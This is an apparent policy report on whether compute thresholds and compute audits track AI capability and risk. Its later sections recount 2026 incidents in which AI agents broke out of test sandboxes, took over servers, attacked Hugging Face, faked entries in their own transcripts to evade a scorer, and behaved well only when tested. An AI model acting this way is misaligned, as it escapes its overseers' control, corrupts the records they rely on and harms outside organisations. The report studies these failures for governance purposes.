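When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took up 90–99% of all training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Much of the change since then has been in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The article compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for pre-training, and spending the same amount on more pre-training would have changed very little. However, o1 also computes for longer when it answers.

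Pre-training compute still matters because reinforcement learning needs a strong base model. The easy gains from reinforcement learning may also be running out. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, it would rise from a tenth of pre-training compute to the same amount within half a year, and after that it could grow only as fast as the developer's whole budget. A threshold on total training compute would then reflect most of the capability gains it had been missing, although one FLOP of reinforcement learning might still add more capability than one FLOP of pre-training.

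The OpenAI curve is consistent with this account. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, pre-training hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and nearly all of the progress over those three years came from later training and reasoning. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The link between compute and capability may have been unusually loose from 2023 to 2025 and have tightened a little since. But the curve may be misleading, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, which affects the measure. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact.

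Distilling a larger model also saves compute. DistilBERT, an early example in Epoch AI's article, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took about 3% of its training compute. Most rules would count only the 3%. Something similar happens when one model generates training text for another. Such text accounted for about a quarter of the pre-training budget of Microsoft's phi-4. The gap is more serious when the smaller model belongs to a different developer, because a developer that distils its own large model had to train that model first, and a regulator would already know about it.

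A model's capability also depends on the compute it uses while answering. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Run-time compute costs money at every use, so people who rely on it need a lot of chips. Relying on run-time compute therefore makes training compute a weaker guide to capability but makes the compute endowment more informative.

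Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits to pre-training loss, which they would not pass until they had better ways to monitor their models. Loss automatically accounts for better pre-training methods, so one employee of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, considers it a much better basis than compute alone. But loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning at all, and companies measure it on different data. Kaplan adds that developers could learn to game it, and he fears that a limit on pre-training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. He would combine capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors who work inside the company.

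### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026, the day Kaplan's post appeared, his colleague Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. His disclosure was a bigger problem for compute thresholds than Kaplan's post. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took far less. He later clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

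McCandlish concludes that compute is a poorer guide to frontier progress than outsiders assume, because much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he warns that a 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold alone could miss capable models and points to Anthropic's proposal for a 10²⁵ threshold.

Nobody outside Anthropic has audited the claim, and the company has an interest in it. It came four days after David Sacks renewed his attack on the 10²⁵ threshold, and it provides an argument for that threshold. But the disclosure also gives competitors useful information, and McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models than models from most other developers. The claim is also consistent with what Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick in 2025, in a note that Simon Willison reproduces. Anthropic said then that Claude 3.7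 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that its future models would be much bigger.

The word "most" in the statement allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, replied in backslashN's thread that the statement is compatible with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. His earlier post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, mentions a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and names Mythos 5 as the probable result. If he is right, California's threshold still covers Anthropic, because a developer needs only one model above the threshold to be covered. It would not cover a company that made only the smaller models.

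Nesov thinks that Claude Opus 4.8 might have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. In that case, its low compute total would reflect distillation as well as better algorithms, and a rival without a model like Mythos 5 could not reach the same result with so little compute. McCandlish's statement doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of better algorithms.

Nesov previously estimated that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and now considers a quarter of that figure. Part of his error may come from the number format. Chips perform 8-bit operations at least twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but each counts as one operation toward a threshold, so a developer that trains in 16-bit arithmetic reports a smaller total for the same chips and training time. Errors of this size in outside estimates would make any correlation between compute and capability among current models harder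 to detect.

### How fast a threshold ages

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP will take 10²⁵ FLOP after 12 × log 10 / log r months.

Estimates of r, the rate of algorithmic progress, vary. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied pre-training between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), or fell roughly threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated a fall of about sixfold a year, which they consider higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

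Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the fastest rates of decline in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Using data from 2023 to 2025, Scher tracked the least compute that any model had so far needed to reach each capability level. The median decline across levels was about sixteenfold a year, and an average using his own weights was about sixtyfold. He calls this a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes, and the gap between the two figures suggests that a few levels with very steep declines have a large influence on the average.

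| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | about 25 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 times | about 15 months |
| Scher, median | 16 times | about 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 times | about 7 months |

The interval around the slowest estimate alone runs from about 17 to 47 months. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. At the central rates, models as capable as those at California's threshold on that date would need only 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, by early 2028 on the first estimate and by August 2026 on the last.

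These studies disagree partly because the first covers only pre-training, while Scher's figures also include reinforcement learning and distillation. Regulators should care about the broader measure, because a developer below the threshold can use every available method. But some of the fast decline comes from distilling large models into small ones, and the decline would probably slow if frontier models stopped improving.

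Older evidence supports the lower end. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites a study in which the compute needed for a given level of image classification fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of only about 1.7 a year. The cost of training one standard classifier, which also reflects cheaper hardware, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of nearly four a year.

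Efficiency may now be improving faster. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI that works on AI research. If efficiency gains sped up in the same proportion, the 25 months in the table would become about 13. But METR's figure covers all capability gains, some of which come from more compute. The LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* offers only a guess that algorithms account for 60–80% of AI progress.

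Even the slow rates are a problem for a threshold that only a legislature can change. The fast rates would make almost any fixed threshold obsolete, even one that an agency reviewed every year.

### From capability to risk

A more capable model can do more harm, but it may also follow its developer's instructions better. To examine how these tendencies show up in benchmarks, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score based on ordinary ability tests. They then measured how strongly results on a range of safety benchmarks correlated with that score and with training compute. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

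Many safety benchmarks in effect measure general capability. Scores for truthfulness, knowledge of ethics and how well users liked the answers rose strongly with capability, so a developer that only trained bigger models would appear to be making them safer. Other properties showed little connection with capability or got worse as it rose, including social bias, flattery of the user, a tendency to seek power in text-based games, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). Knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer network also rose with capability, which makes a model more dangerous.

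Compute is therefore decent evidence of what a model could do for an attacker. Whether the model would refuse is hard to predict from compute, because refusal depends more on what the developer chooses to train for. This supports looking at the developer's conduct, although none of these benchmarks measures logging or control of compute.

No later study appears to have repeated the analysis with the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The nearest equivalent comes from Anthropic, where Kaplan collected automated misalignment scores for four recent models, according to IT之家. Lower scores mean less misbehaviour. The scores fall roughly as model size increases, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This suggests that bigger models behave better, but Kaplan warns that models are also getting better at noticing when they are being tested, and may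 behave well only for the test. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase and the main methods of checking alignment to get worse as loss falls further. If he is right, developers' controls may become less reliable even as the scores improve.

Few developers publish both a model's training compute and its results on tests of dangerous capabilities, so the two are hard to compare. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published by Meta in 2024, reports both. Training the largest model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold, and Meta's trials found no significant benefit to people who used it to plan cyberattacks or chemical and biological attacks. These trials were not independent, since Meta was testing its own model.

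DeepSeek's R1 falls below the compute threshold. Its base model has 37 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for any given token) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reinforcement learning added perhaps a fifth. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a later version and found that, under a common jailbreak, it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models in the comparison, which had probably taken more compute to train, complied with 8%.

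Specialised models are the clearest exception to the link between compute and risk. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, and they think similar tools could play a crucial role in the development of biological weapons. Even the 2023 executive order's special threshold for biological models was a thousand times higher than that.

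### The companies with the most compute

A separate matter is whether the companies with the most compute also have the most capable models. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute four of the largest developers could use, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
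| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | over 100,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the companies is uncertain. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, there is a 62% chance that OpenAI had more compute than Google DeepMind and a 92% chance that it had more than Anthropic. The figure for Anthropic also depends on a leaked memo about the company that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors.

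Much of the uncertainty is about how companies allocate their chips. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but around a third were not yet running, and Epoch AI thinks DeepMind used between a third and two-thirds of the rest. Meta used about half of its running chips for work other than frontier AI, mainly choosing which posts and advertisements to show. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at 10–15% and the combined share of the five best-resourced developers at probably under half. A regulator that counted only chips would therefore flag companies that use most of them for other work. To find out how much compute a frontier developer has, the regulator would need some of the allocation data that a compute audit collects.

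The ranking of the companies' models does not closely follow the table. *My picture of the present in AI* rates DeepMind's models substantially worse at coding, AI research and long autonomous tasks, even though DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic. Epoch AI accepts a ranking of Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google third in sales of AI services to businesses, though sales depend on more than capability. Public rankings also omit unreleased models. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, and that the one from November scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

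Pilz and colleagues still expect the developers that spend most on compute to reach new capabilities first. In their model, rising efficiency has two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance as its cost falls. The performance effect gives every developer a better model for the same money, including those already ahead. New capabilities therefore spread to mid-sized companies and eventually to individuals, but by then the largest spenders have more advanced ones. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to follow the same pattern, so they want the biggest developers to test their models carefully and share what they find.

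The argument depends on the simplifying assumptions that everyone's spending stays constant, everyone has the same access to better algorithms, and developers use only models they have trained themselves. It also includes a performance ceiling, beyond which extra compute adds nothing useful and the leaders would gradually lose their advantage.

The assumption of equal access to algorithms fits the frontier worst. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, and a modest advantage is enough to change how developers rank. OpenAI's estimated compute endowment was about 1.5 times Anthropic's. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could make up that difference by being about four months ahead in its methods. At sixfold a year, it would need a lead of only two and a half months.

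The argument is much stronger when the gap in compute is large. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need about four years to reach the leader's present level at the slowest rate in the earlier table, and a little over one year at the fastest. Reasoning models followed the predicted order: OpenAI, one of the largest holders of compute, released o1 first, and DeepSeek matched much of its performance a few months later with access to far fewer chips. The size of a company's compute endowment is a good way to identify the handful of companies where a dangerous capability is likely to appear first. It is almost no help in ranking those companies, and it will miss the smaller developers that reach the same capability a year or two later.

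## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about both measures

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly got out of test environments and into computer systems that their developers had not meant them to touch. These incidents are the closest thing to outcome data for either measure, because they show which developers lost control of their models and what had gone wrong beforehand. The best documented is the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, learned from six days at OpenAI.

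### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The company had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

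Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them left a message on an internal server that supplied software packages, and others found it. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods.

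The two accounts differ on why the agents broke into another company. OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and they wanted to get around that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

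Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They took less than 13 hours to get from a single server to administrator rights in several clusters. Hugging Face caught the attack and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It published a notice three days later without knowing whose agents they were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, when it received an alert about agents attacking its own systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in.

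### Warnings that OpenAI had

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In May, agents in training runs had begun leaving each other notes on the same kind of server, and by 26 May some had used one to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this around that time.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the server out. Responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they shut it down and rebuilt it with tighter permissions. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

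The monitoring therefore worked at least twice, 23 days and 15 days before OpenAI understood what its agents had done to Hugging Face. The weakness was in how people responded to the alerts. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The new system reads the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. Nobody outside OpenAI has tested the claim, and Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess safeguards or the company's response. Even if the claim is right, staff can still fail to act on a warning. In June they received an alert, identified the cause correctly and let the run continue. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes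 that an alert is false, which addresses the June failure more directly than faster detection does.

### What records existed

OpenAI had a great deal of data about the attack. The investigators worked from two main sources:

- A copy of the part of the server that held the main message board. It contained about 20 million files and folders, of which about 1.2 million were agents' messages or fragments of files they had shared.
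- About 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, with their unedited reasoning. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens.

To check how complete the transcripts were, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the times and checked them against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

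The records were also not entirely trustworthy, because some agents learned to make a transcript show one action while they carried out another. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries of this kind. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out more convincing ones. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the monitors use a different log.

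The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. They say they could not rule out that the model misled them. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from what they published, although they say no unmarked redaction was important to their conclusions.

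None of these records is a compute log like the one Dean and Larsen propose. For the July tests, such a log would have shown an ExploitGym run that OpenAI staff had started, on chips where it was allowed to run. The messages between agents took very little computation, and some of the attack ran on other organisations' machines, which would not appear in OpenAI's log. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, but OpenAI had set those budgets deliberately, so a long run would not have looked odd.

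A compute log would have been more useful on 19 July, when agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own clusters and started workloads there. Responders had to shut down six of these workloads and delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The log should show any workload that has no human owner. But it would have to be stored where the agents could not reach it, because by then they probably had enough access to edit records on the cluster.

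Figures on how OpenAI divides its compute would have been misleading here. The company runs tests like ExploitGym to decide which safeguards a model needs, so it could reasonably count the chip-hours as safety work. A developer that did more of this testing would report using a larger share of its compute for safety, but would also give its agents more opportunities to escape.

### The cases side by side

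The table compares the Hugging Face attack with four other episodes at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The sizes are Epoch AI's estimates of compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. The last column is a judgement about a log that records who or what started each job, on the assumption that somebody reads the log.

| Incident | Developer's size | Model known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP? | What failed | Time to discovery | Could a compute log have shown it? |
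|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early Mythos model leaves its sandbox, April | 1.19 million | No | Isolation, in a deliberate test | Unclear | Unlikely |
| OpenAI: agents in training reach the internet, May | 1.74 million | No | Isolation, permissions | A team saw part of it about two weeks after the first message | Unlikely |
| OpenAI: agents take over an internal server, 26 June to 5 July | 1.74 million | No | Isolation, permissions, response to alerts | One day to the first alert, nine to the shutdown | Unlikely |
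| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face, 8 to 13 July | 1.74 million | No | Isolation, permissions, monitoring | Two days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI | Unlikely |
| OpenAI: agents take over an internal cluster, 19 July | 1.74 million | No | Isolation, permissions | Same day | Probably |
| OpenAI: unreleased model posts to GitHub, disclosed 20 July | 1.74 million | No | Isolation | Unclear | Unlikely |

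The Anthropic and GitHub cases come from KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In the Anthropic case, a researcher challenged the model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did both, then reached the wider internet, which nobody had asked it to do.

"No" in the third column means only that the developer has not published a figure. Several of these models may well be above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the outside estimate for Mythos 5 mentioned earlier is far above it. OpenAI describes its research model as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol" but does not give the training compute of either. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the model behind the year's best-known incident exceeds California's threshold.

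Three of the OpenAI cases in the table involve the same research environment, the same weaknesses and some of the same agents, so they are closer to one long failure than to three independent ones. The table is also far from complete. CalMatters, a nonprofit news site, refers to attacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies.

### Why California's law did not reach the attack

SB 53 requires developers above its compute threshold to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. State officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not count as one, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

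LawAI thinks it is "far from clear" whether the attack counts as a reportable incident under the law. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The attack physically injured nobody, and no known estimate of the damage comes close to $1 billion.

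The fourth category does not require an injury. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, says it covers a frontier model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The category arguably applies here, because agents faked parts of their own records and at least a fifth of those in the investigators' dataset expressed an interest in doing so. But the fakes were small trials, and the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. It is also debatable whether the fakes show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

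KQED goes further than LawAI and reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But an exception for tests would not obviously settle the matter, because ExploitGym was supposed to elicit attacks on an assigned target, and the actual attack was on an outside company.

On all these readings, the gap is in the definition of a reportable incident rather than in the compute threshold, and nobody seems to dispute that OpenAI is a covered developer. The threshold could still have been a second obstacle to reporting, because the fourth category applies only to frontier models. Deception by a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations would fall outside it, however serious. This is a practical problem because Anthropic says most of its 2026 models are below that figure.

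California's expert report of November 2026 is consistent with this diagnosis. CalMatters's list of the report's recommendations includes wider incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, but not a different compute threshold. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), does call for baseline standards for all AI companies, which could make any threshold less important.

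The deadline for reporting an incident may matter as much as the definition of one. OpenAI disclosed the attack one day after linking it to its own agents, so a reporting duty that began on 20 July would have added little. The earlier takeover of the internal server is a better test. If it had been reportable from 5 July, when responders understood what it was, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and a 48-hour deadline on 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted the tests. Even with the shorter deadline, a state official would have had to read the report and intervene within about a day.

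Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now says that California should have kept his earlier bill, SB 1047. Both bills used the same compute threshold, so his complaint is about the duties that apply above it. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted a stronger law by August. According to LawAI, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so those states would have had the same difficulty.

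### The incidents nobody counts

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. A narrow definition of an incident undermines that purpose, because the public record then depends on what developers choose to disclose and what victims happen to notice.

The public hears only about incidents that somebody notices and discloses. In an invented example, one developer has 10 incidents, notices eight and discloses them all. Another has 40, notices four and discloses two. The public record shows eight incidents at the first and two at the second, although the second had four times as many. Good logs and honest reporting make a developer look worse, which is a serious problem for testing whether logs reduce risk.

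The number of known OpenAI incidents probably also depends on how closely the company looked. After July, it reviewed the reasoning in millions of past training and test runs and found misconduct it had missed. A developer that did no such review would have fewer known incidents. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Grande (2026), in *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*, reports the allegation as 80 other incidents. Neither figure is very informative without comparable counts from other companies, and no court has yet examined the claims.

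In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures, and that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had had none. By November, OpenAI's spokesman was telling reporters that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem. He was defending the company against a lawsuit, but the claim is plausible because the laboratories run similar tests.

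The recorded cases also overrepresent attacks on organisations with good security teams, because these victims are more likely to detect an attack and identify its source. Hugging Face could reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A victim with poorer records might have missed the attack or blamed an ordinary criminal.

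There is also no count of uneventful periods. To estimate how often agents escape, we would need to know how many test runs each developer carried out and how many ended without trouble. A company that has twice as many escapes as another but runs ten times as many tests has a lower escape rate per test. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the developers with the most compute, and they probably run more tests of dangerous abilities than smaller companies do, which would explain some of their prominence in the record.

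### What each side can claim

All six cases in the table happened at companies that a compute threshold would single out, which supporters of thresholds can cite as evidence that size works as a first filter. The evidence is weak, because nobody was watching small developers as closely, and size cannot explain why one large developer has an incident and another does not.

They have a better argument in the number of agents involved. Suppose that each test run has a probability p of starting a breakout, and that runs are independent. The chance of at least one breakout in n runs is

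1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking out, a developer that launches 100 agents has about a 1% chance of a breakout, and one that launches 20,000 has about an 86% chance. Only a company with a great deal of compute can run that many long tests at once, so a large compute endowment increases exposure regardless of the model's training compute. These figures assume that the agents act independently, but in July a few agents found the message board and recruited others, which made scale more dangerous than the figures imply.

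The same formula also supports the opposing view. If better controls reduced p a hundredfold, the developer with 20,000 agents would have only about a 2% chance of a breakout. OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model was given the instructions and software environment used in OpenAI's public products. Training compute was the same in both conditions, so it cannot explain the difference. Of the evidence on the incidents, this is the closest to a controlled comparison. However, it comes from preliminary experiments by the company whose conduct was in question, and real controls may work less well when 1,200 agents are working together against them.

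Size also appears to be a poor guide to behaviour. The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent, and about 95% of the attacking agents ran on it. OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched on each model, which weakens the comparison. If 95% of all the agents ran on the research model, agents on either model were equally likely to join the attack.

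Advocates of compute governance can fairly point to failures of control throughout the OpenAI record: shared permissions, weak isolation, and staff who saw a warning and let the tests continue. But the record does not show that careful developers avoid such incidents, because no large developer with independently verified controls is available for comparison. The cases also support some parts of the advocates' programme much more than others. Limits on what agents may do and clear authority to stop a run would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, whereas a record of chip-hours would have listed it as a routine safety test.

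## How an audit of compute use would work

Outsiders could examine how a developer divides its compute among purposes and who or what can use it. Most published audit designs concern how compute is divided, although the attack on Hugging Face came mainly from poor control over what agents could do. No frontier developer appears to have undergone a full audit of either kind. The designs can show that a measurement is possible, but nobody has tested whether the measurements would predict incidents.

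### From job logs to a published figure

The audit that Dean and Larsen propose starts from their database of chip-hours. Besides the type of chip and the time, each entry holds details that depend on the type of job:

| Type of job | Who or what started it | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | A named owner, and the agent that launched the job, if any | Code and datasets; links to any jobs or agents that this job started |
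| Serving customers | The customer's login or access key | Model, amount of text, whether the text feeds into training, and usually the transcript |
| Using models inside the company | An internal access key | The same, plus links to any research jobs the model launched |
| Monitoring | A named owner | Model, amount of text, and links to the jobs under watch |

The links matter because an agent that uses little compute can start an experiment that uses a great deal. If a customer's contract forbids the company from keeping data, transcripts will be missing, and an auditor would see how much text a model processed but not what it was about.

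Next, the company converts hours on different chips into H100-equivalents so that it can add them up. The conversion rate is partly a choice, because a new chip may improve more in arithmetic speed than in memory speed, or the reverse. Training depends mainly on arithmetic speed, while serving customers often depends more on memory speed. For example, if a developer uses 100,000 H100s for research and 100,000 newer chips for customers, research takes 33% of the compute when each newer chip counts as two H100s and 25% when it counts as three. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the rates they use.

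The company then uses both AI models and people to classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even when it also serves safety. This includes training runs, experiments with algorithms, data preparation and any use of models inside the company to support them. Idle compute is a separate category for spare chips, breakdowns and new equipment that is not yet running.

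In the invented example, capabilities research takes 64% of the company's compute. Another 2% serves customers but also produces text that the company later trains on, which brings the total for capabilities to 66%. Safeguards that check for misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and the rest goes to customers or sits idle.

The company might publish these shares every two weeks, together with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects not classified as capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. A sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project if a tenth of that compute is in the wrong category, but only about a 45% chance if a fiftieth is, and somebody would still have to recognise the mistake from a short description.

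Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires. Later they would move it somewhere with heavier penalties for false statements, such as a company's financial reports. They expect the penalties to make chief executives and boards check the figures for themselves.

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure, partly by checking that the entries, including idle time, add up to the total chip-hours available. For a developer with one million H100-equivalents, that total is 336 million chip-hours in two weeks. Cloud companies could confirm how many chips they supplied but know much less about what each job was for, so the total is easier to verify than the share used for each purpose.

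The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short brief, lists the amount of compute and its allocation to training or to running models among the things that inspectors could verify at the time or soon after. But this division is much coarser than the one Dean and Larsen need. It is also unclear in reinforcement learning, because the model has to run many times to produce the attempts it learns from.

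### Two developers compared

Dean and Larsen illustrate two ways a company could allocate its compute. In one, the company develops new models as fast as it can and uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research. In the other, it has deliberately slowed down and uses 20% for capabilities research and 51% to serve customers. Suppose the fast company has one million H100-equivalents and the slow one has two million. These sizes are invented, though one million is in the range that Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic and Meta at the end of 2025.

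| | Fast developer | Slow developer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute endowment | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share for capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Compute for capabilities research | 660,000 | 400,000 |
| Compute for serving customers | 210,000 | 1,020,000 |

The slow developer has twice as much total compute as the fast developer but uses about 40% less for capabilities research. It uses less whenever the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research is under half the fast developer's share, which here means below 33%.

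A compute threshold would treat the two companies alike. If each H100-equivalent sustains 400 trillion operations per second, the fast developer's research compute could train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in four to five days, and the slow developer's in just over seven. Both could cross California's threshold whenever they chose, so an allocation audit would provide information that the threshold cannot.

The reversal applies to the pace of research, not to overall risk. If the two companies have equally good methods, the fast one will probably have more capable models soon. But the slow one uses about five times as much compute to serve customers, so a flaw in its models could affect many more people. It could also return to research quickly, since it already has the chips. An auditor can't tell from the endowments or the shares whether either company's controls work.

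### How accurate the shares could be

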